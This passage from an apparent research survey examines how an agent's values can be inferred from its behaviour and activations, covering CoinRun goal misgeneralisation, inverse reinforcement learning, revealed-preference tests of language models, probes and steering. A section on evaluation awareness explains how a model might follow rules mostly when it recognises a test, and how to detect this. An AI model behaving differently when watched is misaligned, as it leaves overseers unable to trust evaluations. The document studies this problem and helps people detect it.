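The researchers also examined the critic, a part of the network that estimates long-run value and helps train the part that chooses actions. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. When the agent could pass through the wall, the estimate was highest just before it did so. An agent that followed these estimates would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it. So even the value function that the network had learned wrongly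 predicted the agent's behaviour in the new levels.

An agent may fail in a new situation because it has the wrong goal or because it is lost. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path. The agent could be heading for some particular place, or it could be following a fixed rule that links what it sees to a move. They tested this method on grid paths they had constructed to imitate each kind of failure. The probability that the agent was heading somewhere was 99.99% for efficient paths to the goal's old position, and 6.7% for paths that wandered at random unless they met a memorised route. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to decide which goals to consider and how likely each one is.

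*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies the same problem in similar games. It separates distinguishing levels, where the intended goal and a proxy require different behaviour, from non-distinguishing levels, where they don't. In two games about cheese, agents did well in the non-distinguishing levels whatever the training method and mix of levels, so success there was no evidence of which goal they had learned. In the distinguishing levels, agents that scored lower on the intended goal scored higher on the proxy. This suggests that the agents that failed were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy, although training had never rewarded it directly.

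*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves the general result that training an agent in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. It also notes that knowing an agent's beliefs can help us predict its behaviour in new situations, but only if we already know its goal. The result doesn't establish how often misgeneralisation happens. The coin experiment remains a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain the concept. But we can't infer from an agent that plays one simple game how often much larger models, trained on far more varied data, learn the wrong goal.

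### Rewards for places the agent never goes

Skalse and colleagues prove that a softmax agent's trajectories determine its rewards only up to potential shaping, changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same, and masking of transitions that the agent can never reach. Masking a set of transitions means letting their rewards take any values. If the coin is always on the right, the agent can never touch a coin in the middle of a level, so the reward for doing so could be anything.

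An argmax agent leaves more of the world unobserved, because it never takes an action that it thinks is worse. Its choices still place a limit on rewards elsewhere, since going there can't be better than what it does. Suppose the agent in the two-room example always stays in B, earning nothing, and never uses a door from B to a third room, C. It can return from C to B at no cost, and the discount factor is 0.5. Both of these explanations fit:

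| | Going through the door | Each step spent in C | Value of using the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes C | −1 | −500 | −1 |
| Likes C but hates the door | −600 | 500 | −100 |

In the second case, C is worth 1,000 to an agent already there but only 500 to an agent in B, which isn't enough to make up for going through the door. We could tell these agents apart by carrying them into C, where the first would leave at once and the second would stay.

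*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a version of the identification result that covers continuous states and actions, for softmax agents with an entropy bonus and a fixed number of steps. Given the starting conditions and dynamics, behaviour determines the rewards up to potential shaping and changes that affect only situations with zero probability. In theory, these agents give every action some chance, so the situations with zero probability are the same whatever the rewards are.

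In practice, a positive probability can be too small to matter. If using the door scores 100 less than staying and the temperature is 1, the agent uses the door about once in 10⁴³ visits. The theorem treats C as part of the support, but no one would ever see the agent there.

### New dynamics

An observer can see every possible transition and still mispredict the agent's behaviour when the dynamics change. The agent's choices reveal only the average reward of each action's possible outcomes under the current dynamics. Skalse and colleagues use the term S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state, for a change to the rewards that preserves these averages.

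Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right has an equal chance of going right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, and the other directions work the same way. The grid has no edges, because an agent that leaves one side reappears on the opposite side. Here are two sets of rewards that an observer of this agent couldn't distinguish:

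| Direction in which the agent actually moves | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both reward functions, since (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. But if the grid stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward function goes right and an agent with the second goes left. Both agents have already made these kinds of moves many times, but now they can choose a straight move without risking a diagonal one.

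Even a tiny change in the dynamics can reverse the prediction if the rewards are extreme enough. Suppose moving straight right earns −1,999 and each diagonal earns 1,001. The average reward on the slippery grid is still 1. If the chance of going straight rises from 33.3% to 34%, and the diagonals share the rest equally, the average falls to −19.

A small change in the discount factor can have the same effect. Suppose an agent can go straight to an exit or stop at a shop on the way. We add 900 to the reward for entering the shop and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel, so the agent behaves as before. At 0.89 they make the detour worth 10 more, and at 0.91, 10 less.

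Skalse and Abate prove that no observed policy can guarantee a safe transfer when the dynamics or the discount factor changes. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how differently the functions rank policies. Whatever the agent did in the old environment, reward functions that fit its behaviour can be the maximum distance apart in the new one. This holds even if the dynamics change only slightly and in only one state. It also holds for a change in the discount factor, provided that the agent's actions affect where it goes next in at least one state.

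These theorems describe the worst case, so they are less worrying if we have reason to exclude extreme rewards. In the slippery grid, suppose we know that every reward is between −2 and 2. Raising the chance of going straight to 34% then changes the average for going right by at most 0.02. But the two reward functions in the table also lie within these limits, and the best direction still differs between them when the slipperiness is removed completely. Limits on rewards can therefore justify predictions about slightly different dynamics without justifying predictions about very different ones.

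### Agents that behave differently when tested

Putting an agent in a new situation can reveal more about its values, but not if the agent behaves differently because someone is testing it. A driver who slows down only for speed cameras looks careful in every photograph, and putting cameras on other roads won't show how she drives where there are none.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. If every recorded situation is a test and shows signs of being one, the record fits both a model that always follows the rules and a model that follows them only when tested. A new test with the same signs doesn't distinguish between the two.

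The problem can be serious even if the agent recognises tests imperfectly. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 10% of ordinary tasks for tests. If it follows a rule every time it thinks it is being tested and half the time otherwise, it will follow the rule in 90% of tests but only 55% of ordinary tasks.

| | Share it takes to be tests | How often it follows the rule |
|---|---|---|
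| Tests | 80% | 90% |
| Ordinary tasks | 10% | 55% |

An observer who assumed that the test results applied to ordinary use would expect the model to follow the rule 90% of the time, instead of 55%. Measuring how well the model recognises tests wouldn't reveal this gap by itself, because a model could recognise every test and behave the same way anyway. The observer also needs to know whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, and could find out by giving it the same tasks with and without the signs of a test. If the model recognised only 10% of the tests without those signs, it would follow the rule in 55% of them, as in ordinary use.

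A difference between the two versions wouldn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone. It might have learned different habits for the two kinds of text, just as the web agent described earlier made different choices when the same information was in a different order. The difference also wouldn't show that the model had two sets of values, as the behaviour of the mice in the maze didn't show that they had three. The driver, for example, may care about fines wherever she is, but she can get them only near a camera.

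### Assumptions that allow predictions

In all these cases, it is wrong to conclude that the fitted value function also governs the agent's choices in new situations. We can still say that, in levels with the coin at the right-hand end, the agent chooses as if it were maximising a reward for reaching that end. To say anything about other levels, we need an assumption that connects them to the ones we have seen.

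Researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For CoinRun, these could be touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, with the same two weights in every level. In the original training levels, the agent always does both at once, so its behaviour can reveal only the sum of the weights. If the sum is 10, the weights could be 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 1,010 and −1,000.

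Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that two sets of such weights lead to the same behaviour exactly when the difference between their rewards is potential shaping, ignoring situations with zero probability. If no two sets lead to the same behaviour, the squared error in the estimated weights is roughly inversely proportional to the number of observed trajectories, even if the agent doesn't visit every state. Observing the agent in levels with the coin in a few different places could therefore be enough to determine both weights, and to predict what it would do in levels we had never seen.

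These predictions can be wrong if the list of features is incomplete. If every coin in the data were yellow, we wouldn't know whether the weight for coins applied to red ones. An observer who left colour off the list would confidently predict how the agent treats red coins without any evidence for it.

One could also assume that the true reward function is probably simple. Skalse and Abate explain that a learning algorithm that also looks for simple functions will then probably get close to the truth, provided that, among simple reward functions, errors in the assumed decision rule don't cause large errors in the inferred reward. But "reach the coin" and "go right" are both simple. Langosco and colleagues suggest that networks tend to learn proxies that use features that are simpler for the network, or that provide rewards more often. A person might think the coin is the obvious point of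 the game, while going right might be easier for a network to learn.

We can also use evidence from other agents to predict what an agent will do in new situations. Langosco and colleagues observed the same misgeneralisation when they repeated the training with different random seeds. Someone who had seen several of these agents run past the coin could reasonably expect the next one to do the same, even if they had watched it only in levels with the coin on the right. This prediction relies on how similar agents behaved outside the original levels, so the evidence is weaker if the new agent's design or training is different.

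### Choosing a separating test

To choose a test, we look for a situation where the hypotheses' predictions differ as much as possible. Moving the coin to a random place may not be the best test. Suppose an agent that wants the coin would get it in 95% of random levels, while an agent that only goes right would hit it by accident in 55%. One success then favours the hypothesis that the agent wants the coin by only 95 to 55, or about 1.7 to 1. If we put the coin in an alcove that the second agent would enter only 5% of the time, and the first agent would still get it 95% of the time, one success favours that hypothesis by 19 to 1.

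We should also check that the agent can reach the alcove, because an agent that wants the coin but can't make the jump would fail the test. We could block the main path in another level, so that the agent can only reach the right-hand end through the same alcove. If it makes the jump there but ignores a coin in the alcove when the main path is open, lack of skill is a poor explanation for ignoring the coin.

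It also helps to change one thing at a time. If we moved the coin, changed its colour and made the floor slippery in the same level, we wouldn't know which change had affected the agent. We may also need another test for each new hypothesis, as with the wall that the agent could pass through. Each result extends the range of situations in which we know what the agent does. If an agent climbs to a coin in an alcove, we know it doesn't just go right, but we still don't know what it would do if there were two coins, or if it had to give up something else to get one.

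## Tests that a value-based description can fail

When the CoinRun agent ran past the coin, an observer could stop saying that it valued coins and say instead that it valued going right. After another surprise, the observer could switch to a third value function. The value-form claim is only that the agent's choices follow some score function, so the observer can keep it after every switch. If the claim is compatible with any behaviour, we can't use it to predict what the agent will do.

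### A utility function for every agent

If any score function is allowed, the claim that an agent maximises one can't fail. An agent's history is the full sequence of its observations and actions. For any deterministic agent, we can assign a score of 1 to every history in which the agent acts exactly as it does, and 0 to every other history. The agent then always gets the maximum score. This works equally well for a chess program and for a robot that spins on the spot whenever it sees a dog. (For an agent that chooses at random but gives every action some probability, the logarithm of its policy can serve the same purpose, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes.) We have to know what the agent does before we can write such a function, so the function can't predict anything.

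AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point about coherent agents, whose choices maximise some utility function. Any behaviour is consistent with coherence, because the agent could rank the actual history above all others. The AI researcher Rohin Shah concludes that coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts replies that coherence can matter without excluding any behaviour, if it makes some behaviour more probable.

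Probabilities help separate useful claims from empty ones. Suppose we offer an agent an apple or a biscuit twenty times, and it takes the apple every time. If it has a fixed preference, equally likely to be for either food, the probability of this record is one half. If it has a utility function over histories, and every sequence of twenty choices is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability is about one in a million. Both hypotheses fit the record, but it favours a fixed preference by about 500,000 to 1. A fixed preference also predicts another apple next time, while the utility function over histories makes an apple and a biscuit equally likely.

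### Fixing the claim in advance

The value-form claim can be refuted only if we fix the state description, the choice rule and the class of permitted scores before we see the choices. Otherwise, we could explain away a change of behaviour by adding a variable to the state, changing the choice rule, or letting an option's score change from one occasion to the next.

Suppose the options are foods, the state includes nothing else, the agent follows the argmax rule, and each food has one score, with no ties. We offer the agent every pair of foods once. The table shows how many of the possible sets of choices fit some ranking of the foods.

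| Foods | Pairs | Possible sets of answers | Sets that fit a ranking | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 38% |
| 6 | 15 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 45 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million | 0.00001% |

An agent that chose between each pair of foods by tossing a coin would pass three times out of four if there were three foods, so a pass is weak evidence. With ten foods, it would almost certainly fail.

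### Choices that go in a circle

With three foods, the two sets of answers that don't fit are cycles. Let a, b and c be an apple, a biscuit and a carrot. Suppose the agent chooses a from {a, b}, b from {b, c} and c from {a, c}. As with the agent whose tastes changed during the day, no strict score on the foods alone fits, because u(a) would have to be greater than itself. (Three equal scores would fit, so the claim has to exclude ties.)

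Revealed-preference conditions, as economists call them, are restrictions that choices must satisfy if a score function of a given kind produced them. If no two options have the same score and the agent always chooses the highest-scoring one available, the only condition is that the choices contain no cycles. To check this, we draw an arrow from each chosen option to every option it was chosen over. If following the arrows never leads back to where we started, we can list the options so that every arrow points down the list, and number them from the bottom up. Those numbers are a score function that fits the choices, even if the agent never chose between some pairs of options.

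An agent with circular choices can lose money and gain nothing. Suppose it would choose a biscuit over a carrot, an apple over a biscuit and a carrot over an apple, and will pay a penny for each of these swaps. If it starts with a carrot and makes all three swaps, it ends up with a carrot again and is three pennies poorer.

We can rescue the value-form claim by letting a food's score depend on the menu.

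| Menu | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 1 | 0 | |
| {b, c} | | 1 | 0 |
| {a, c} | 0 | | 1 |

These scores fit the cycle perfectly, but if the agent had chosen differently, we could have swapped a 1 and a 0 and fitted that too. They also don't predict what the agent will take from {a, b, c}. If each food had kept the same score in every menu, then an agent that chose a over b and b over c would be predicted to take the apple (a) both from {a, c} and from all three foods.

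A narrower rescue of the value-based description keeps more of its predictive power. Suppose the apple was on the left in the first menu, the biscuit in the second and the carrot in the third. A single bonus for the left-hand position then explains all three choices and predicts that swapping the sides will reverse them. If the agent makes the same circular choices after the swap, this rescue also fails, and we might look for another difference between the menus, such as the time of day they were offered.

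### Adding a third option

A softmax agent can produce a cycle of choices by chance, so it needs a different test. If its scores are fixed, the odds of it choosing a over b depend only on the temperature and the difference between the scores of a and b, so adding c to the menu should leave those odds unchanged. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For example, if a scores 1, b and c score 0, and the temperature is 1, the agent should choose a about 2.7 times as often as b, whether or not c is on the menu.

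| | a | b | c | Odds of a against b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed with two foods | 73% | 27% | | 2.7 |
| Predicted with three | 58% | 21% | 21% | 2.7 |
| Observed with three | 45% | 45% | 10% | 1.0 |

The prediction for c depends on its score, but no score for c could produce the last row. If there are enough trials to rule out chance, this agent cannot be making softmax choices with fixed scores.

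This failure also disappears if scores can depend on the menu, with a scoring 1 more than b when c is absent and the same as b when c is present. With ten foods and a known temperature, fixed scores have nine free differences, which predict the choice probabilities in all 1,013 menus of two or more foods. Menu-dependent scores have 4,097 free differences, one for each independent probability in those menus, so they can fit every possible result.

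An agent with ordinary values can fail this test. Suppose that each day an agent craves either apples or biscuits, with equal probability, and takes whichever it craves. We then add a second biscuit identical to the first. The agent still takes the apple half the time and now takes each biscuit a quarter of the time, so the odds of the apple against the original biscuit rise from 1 to 2. Softmax choice with fixed scores predicts that the agent takes each option a third of the time. The softmax rule is wrong here because it treats the noise in each option's score as independent, while a craving for biscuits affects both biscuits equally. A model with one shared craving for biscuits would fit these choices, but could still fail other tests.

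We can compare ways of rescuing a value-based description by fitting each model to some of the choices and measuring how well it predicts the rest. We should hold out whole menus, not just some of the trials with each menu. Otherwise menu-dependent scores will predict the held-out choices well, because those scores were fitted to the agent's other choices from the same menus. They make no predictions for a new menu, whereas fixed scores and a position bonus still do. We should also compare each model with a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common choice.

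### What a failure rejects

Three situations are easy to confuse.

| What we observe | What follows |
|---|---|
| The agent takes b from {a, b} | The claim that it likes a best is false, but a ranking still fits |
| Its choices go in a circle | No strict, fixed scores on the foods fit |
| It takes a from {a, b}, and we see nothing else | No claim has failed, and three rankings fit |

A specific-value claim fails in the first row, and a restricted version of the value-form claim fails in the second. The last row is ambiguous, which more data could resolve, and it isn't evidence that the agent lacks a ranking. A cycle shows that the state description, the choice rule and the class of scores can't all be right, but it isn't evidence that the agent has no values. We need further tests to find out which of the three was wrong.

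### Language models choosing investments

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) applied tests like these to twelve models. Seven had public weights and 8 to 70 billion parameters, and five were proprietary, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. Each question described investment portfolios by their expected return, from 2% to 18%, and their standard deviation, a measure of risk, from 10% to 55%. The model had to answer immediately with one letter. The researchers read the open models' logits and estimated most of the proprietary models' choice probabilities from repeated answers. For most tests, they also swapped the labels and averaged the two results to remove any bias towards a position.

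They scored each model on six diagnostics, where 1 is perfect.

| Diagnostic | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answering with one of the letters offered | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Choosing equally often between two copies of one portfolio | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | Preferring a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 for all models |
| Continuity | Passing through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1 for all models |
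| Transitivity | Preferring a to c after preferring a to b and b to c | 0.857 to 1 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeping the odds of a against b when a portfolio worse than both is added | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The high transitivity scores are meaningful, since a model that ordered each pair at random would score about 0.5. However, a third of the test's comparisons were easy because one portfolio was better in both respects. Monotonicity tests something more specific than having values, because a consistent gambler who liked risk could fail it.

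The scores for independence are harder to compare, because the index measures the absolute change in the log-odds and so penalises decisive models more. A score of 0.122 corresponds to the odds changing by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 to a change of about 17%. A model that tossed a fair coin between the portfolios would score 1, because its odds would never change. Gemma 4, which had the lowest score, also had the largest logit differences, and Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest, had the smallest.

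Buchanan and Foster state that position bias has no economic consequence because models show it only when the portfolios are identical. Their results for the seven open models contradict this. The models chose the same position in both layouts 14% of the time when neither portfolio was better in both respects, and 42% of the time when the portfolios were designed to be about equally attractive. The bias also varied with the menus, so a single position bonus wouldn't account for it. Qwen 3 8B, for example, favoured option A on average in one set and option B in another. Averaging the two layouts removes a separate bias for each pair, so the good transitivity scores show that the models have consistent rankings only after this correction.

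Buchanan and Foster then fitted a particular score function:

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²)

Here μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. Every model had a positive β, from about 0.003 to 0.011. Given a choice between a portfolio with a 10% return and a standard deviation of 30% and one with a 5% return and a standard deviation of 10%, a model takes the safer one if its β is above about 0.0057. Models at opposite ends of the range therefore choose different portfolios.

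These values depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers presented the same information more compactly, the β of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is close to indifference to risk. The formula explained 89% of the variation in its logit differences with either wording. The claim that this model has one level of risk aversion therefore fails, but the narrower claim that it follows a score of this form is still fairly well supported within each wording. We could let β depend on the wording, but then we couldn't predict the model's choices under a third wording without testing that wording too.

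The researchers also trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have β values of 0.0001 and 0.0045. On menus held out of training, they estimated β as 0.00009 and 0.00456. The formula explained over 99% of the variation, so the method can recover a preference of this form when a model has one. Both copies also scored at least 0.8 for independence, though the training had directly penalised violations of it.

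### Language models making diagnoses

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning) on four kinds of medical case: structural heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of the condition and, in a separate prompt, chose to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then looked for the fixed penalties for a false positive, a false negative and a deferral that best explained the decisions, assuming softmax choice.

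This form of score makes definite predictions. Suppose the penalties are 1 for a false positive, 4 for a false negative and 0.5 for a deferral. Leaving noise aside, the model should rule the condition out when its probability is below 12.5%, defer between 12.5% and 50%, and make the diagnosis above 50%. Other penalties move these boundaries or remove the middle range, but no positive penalties would lead a model to diagnose patients at 30% and rule the condition out at 60%.

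Yamin and colleagues counted how often each decision was the best one according to the model's own probabilities and a given set of costs. They did this first with the model's stated costs and then with the costs that best fitted its decisions. They repeated the second calculation after adding the true probability to the prompt.

| Model | Stated costs | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, true probability given |
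|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The stated costs are specific-value claims, and the models' decisions are mostly evidence against them. The fitted costs do better but leave between 18% and 39% of the ordinary decisions unexplained. High scores can also be easy to get. A model that deferred every time would score 100%, because a deferral cost of zero makes deferring the best choice for every patient, and Yamin and colleagues report that some models came close to doing this.

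A harder test is whether the fitted costs can predict the effect of a new prompt. The researchers told the models which costs to use, and forecast the improvement by replacing the fitted costs with the stated ones while keeping the probabilities the same. The forecasts correlated with the actual improvements at 0.56. Using costs fitted to the decisions made after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.91, but those costs already contain information about the results.

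The researchers also tried giving the models the true probabilities instead, and forecast the improvement by changing the probabilities and keeping the costs fixed. This time the correlation was −0.26, so larger forecast improvements tended to go with smaller actual ones. Refitting the costs after the prompt raised the correlation to 0.75. The models acted as if deferring now had a higher cost, although the prompt didn't mention costs. A description with separate beliefs and fixed costs therefore fails to predict behaviour across these prompts. Costs that vary with the prompt fit much better, but, like menu-dependent scores, they need new data for every new prompt.

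### Measuring goal-directedness

Some researchers measure the degree to which a goal explains behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, discuss a 2024 definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues. On this definition, an agent's decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the decision well by assuming that the agent optimises that function.

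Suppose a mouse reaches a fork with cheese on the left. We can predict its turns with a softmax rule that values only cheese, choose the temperature that fits best, and compare the average log-probability the rule gives those turns with what a coin toss would give them. If the mouse always goes left, the improvement is 0.69, the maximum with two options. If it goes left 90% of the time, the improvement is 0.37, and if it goes left half the time, there is none. The measure needs a named goal, because if we could choose any utility function after seeing the behaviour, we could choose one that rewards whatever the agent did, and every deterministic agent would get the maximum score.

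If there is no cheese in the maze, both turns have the same utility, so the score is zero however the mouse behaves. Rajcic and Søgaard object that wandering at random is then indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They describe a remedy by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which is to measure an agent's abilities separately and ask how fully it uses them for the goal. For example, a mouse that finds the cheese in 40% of mazes may be trying hard if its sense of smell would allow at most 45%, and hardly trying if it would allow 95%.

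Rajcic and Søgaard's main objection to measuring goal-directedness is that the result depends on how the observer describes the agent and its goals. Suppose two mice compete for the same cheese, and one walks away. It may be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. A model that treats the other mouse as part of the environment can't represent a bluff, so it gives the bluffer a low score. Models in which each mouse reasons about the other can represent it, but the calculations quickly become impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective property of the agent, and that a measurement shows only how well a particular model fits the agent.

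This is a good reason to report the model along with the score, but it doesn't make the score arbitrary. Two observers who agree on the maze, the goal and the choice rule will calculate the same score from the same behaviour, and that score may be low. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves don't regard the measures as fundamentally misguided. They want researchers to state their assumptions and use the measures only where they apply.

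Another question is how to distinguish a goal from a more detailed version of it, such as wanting cheese from wanting only cheddar. In a maze where the only cheese is cheddar, both goals get the same score. We can reduce this ambiguity by putting mozzarella on the left and nothing on the right. A mouse that wants any cheese will go left, while one that wants only cheddar will have no reason to prefer either side.

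## Evidence from inside a neural network

An observer who can't tell what an agent values from its behaviour may be able to look inside it. A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes on the results. These results, called activations, vary with the input, and a researcher with access to the network can record them all.

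We can answer some questions that an agent's behaviour leaves open by examining its internals. For example, reading the corridor robot's program would show whether it calculates Q-values or follows a fixed list of moves. In a large network, it is harder to tell which quantities the activations represent and whether the network uses them to choose actions.

### Reading a quantity from activations

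A linear probe estimates a quantity from a layer's activations with the formula

estimate = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers record activations for many inputs for which they already know the quantity, choose the w and b that give the best estimates, and then test the probe on new inputs.

A probe can't distinguish two quantities if one is always a fixed multiple of the other plus a constant. Suppose a network controls the robot in the corridor, and a probe recovers the Q-values for the docking reward. Multiplying those Q-values by 9 and subtracting 10 gives the Q-values for the step cost. For example, the Q-value for moving from the far cell becomes 9 × 0.9 − 10 = −1.9. Changing the probe's w and b does the same arithmetic, so a probe can recover the Q-values for the step cost just as accurately. The trapdoor breaks this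 relationship, but it also makes the two robots behave differently.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives a similar example. It tests whether language models that read the output of a random process represent beliefs about the hidden state of that process. For one process, called Mess3, these beliefs are linearly equivalent to predictions of the next symbol, so a linear probe cannot show which of the two a model represents.

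A probe also cannot show whether an agent wants more or less of a quantity. Reversing the signs of the probe's weights w and bias b turns a probe for reward into a probe for its negative, so a robot that maximises a reward and one that minimises it could give the same readings.

### Correct readouts and wrong choices

A language model may make a poor choice because it failed to represent the consequences, or because it represented them but didn't use them. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) investigates this with probes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B.

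The models did two tasks. In Grid, a model has 24 steps to reach a goal on a 5 × 5 map with obstacles. It observes only the neighbouring cells, but the prompt lists everything it has observed so far. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a model looks for a product that matches an instruction and gets a score from 0 to 1 for what it buys. The models often did badly. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on only 12.6% of the Grid maps, and on 81.2% of them it got into a loop, alternating between two actions.

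Luo and colleagues defined the value of an action differently in each environment. In Grid, they used the negative of the length of the shortest path to the goal after each move, so shorter paths scored higher. They calculated this length from the cells the model had observed, treating unobserved cells as free. In WebShop, they considered only clicks on products. For each candidate product, they had the model continue from that click 40 times and averaged the final scores.

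They then fitted probes to activations from before the model began its answer. In Grid, a probe estimated the values of all four moves from the activations at the end of the prompt. In WebShop, a probe compared the activations for two products and predicted which had the higher average score. The table shows how often the probe's readout and the model's policy disagreed about the best action and one of them was right.

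| Task and model | Readout right, policy wrong | Readout wrong, policy right |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 58.3% | 1.8% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 34.2% | 0.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 43.9% | 8.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 39.8% | 9.5% |

Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation. Part of the gap arises because they fitted the Grid probe to correct answers from 1,200 maps and gave the models no such training. But the probe also ranked moves correctly where an obstacle forced a detour, and counting rows and columns to the goal gives the wrong ranking in those cases. This suggests that the networks had already done some of the route-finding.

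Luo and colleagues chose to have the probe estimate a measure of success at the task. Decoding that value shows that the information is available in the activations. It doesn't show that the value is the model's own, or that the model wants to reach the goal and knows the best move but fails to make it. A model could have this information without wanting to reach the goal, just as a taxi driver can know how far it is to the airport without wanting to go there.

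At least two explanations fit the results in Grid. A model may value reaching the goal but be bad at acting on what it represents, or it may favour moves like its recent ones and represent distances only because doing so helps it process a prompt about a map. Either model would have accurate readouts and make poor choices.

### Changing activations

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by changing its activations while it runs and seeing how the output changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes one way to do this, called activation patching. Suppose a model reads "A B C D" and later "A B C", and correctly predicts D. Researchers run it again with random words in place of the second "A B C", so that it no longer predicts D. They then repeat this second run but copy in one component's activations from the original run. If the model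 predicts D again, the copied activations carried enough information to restore the prediction.

A simpler intervention, steering, adds a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, gives the example of testing whether a model uses information about gender. A researcher fits a probe for gender, makes a steering vector from the probe's weights and checks whether adding it changes the output.

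Changing an activation that a probe reads may not change the agent's choice, even when the network uses the information the probe finds there. Suppose two activations, x and y, both equal the value of an action, and later layers use only y. If a probe reads the value from x alone, increasing x would change the readout but not the choice. When the value changes naturally, x and y change together, so copying a natural change in both activations would affect the choice.

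Luo and colleagues compared steering along the probe's direction with a method of copying natural changes, which they call Natural Value Transport. In Grid, it works as follows:

1. Take a prompt in which the model has just observed an obstacle, and make a copy in which that cell is free.
2. Record how the activations and the decoded values of the four moves differ between the two prompts.
3. From many such pairs, fit a linear transformation that converts a difference in values into a difference in activations.
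4. When the model is about to choose, use the transformation to find the change in activations that goes with a higher value for the move the readout favours and a lower value for the move the model favours. Add that change to the activations.

In WebShop, they fitted the transformation to differences between products on the same page.

Steering along the probe's direction by the amount the readout implied had little effect on the models' choices. Making the change as large as the learned transformation's helped in some layers, but not consistently across tasks. The learned transformation shifted choices towards the favoured action more consistently, especially in later layers. Neither random changes of the same size nor scrambled transformations reproduced this pattern.

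Steering with the learned transformation also improved results on whole tasks. On 100 new Grid maps, the smaller Qwen model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, GPT-OSS-20B's from 58% to 64% and the larger Qwen model's from 59% to 68%. Average WebShop scores rose by 0.03 to 0.09. The smallest gain in Grid was only six maps, so some of it may be luck.

These results don't show that the transformation changed what the models valued. In Grid, the prompts in each pair differed on whether a cell was blocked. A model would avoid a route it had come to believe was blocked, just as it would avoid one it had come to value less, so its choice doesn't show whether its beliefs or its values changed. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prompt may change more than value information. They also fitted a separate probe that recovered all 25 cells of the observed map in 72% to 80% of cases. If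 this probe were applied after steering and the decoded map stayed the same while the choice changed, a change of belief about obstacles would be less plausible.

The causal evidence supports the narrower claim that, in these tasks, certain changes to a model's activations make it more likely to take the action that the readout favours. To show that a model chooses by comparing the decoded values, we would also want to find that removing this information worsens its choices, and that raising the decoded value of a bad move makes the model choose it. The relationship should also hold in new situations, unlike in CoinRun, where the critic's estimates peaked at the wall but the agent ran straight through it.

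Even if a network passed all these tests, its reward function could be undetermined, because the docking reward and the step cost would fit the corridor robot's comparisons equally well.

### Different vectors with the same effect

A steering vector that changes a trait doesn't necessarily represent that trait. Suppose the later layers of a network use only the sum of two activations. Adding (1, 0), (0, 1) or (100, −99) to them has the same effect on the output, although the vectors point in very different directions.

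Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For a small steering vector v, the change in the output is approximately Jv, where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to each activation. If another vector u has no effect, so that Ju = 0, then

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv

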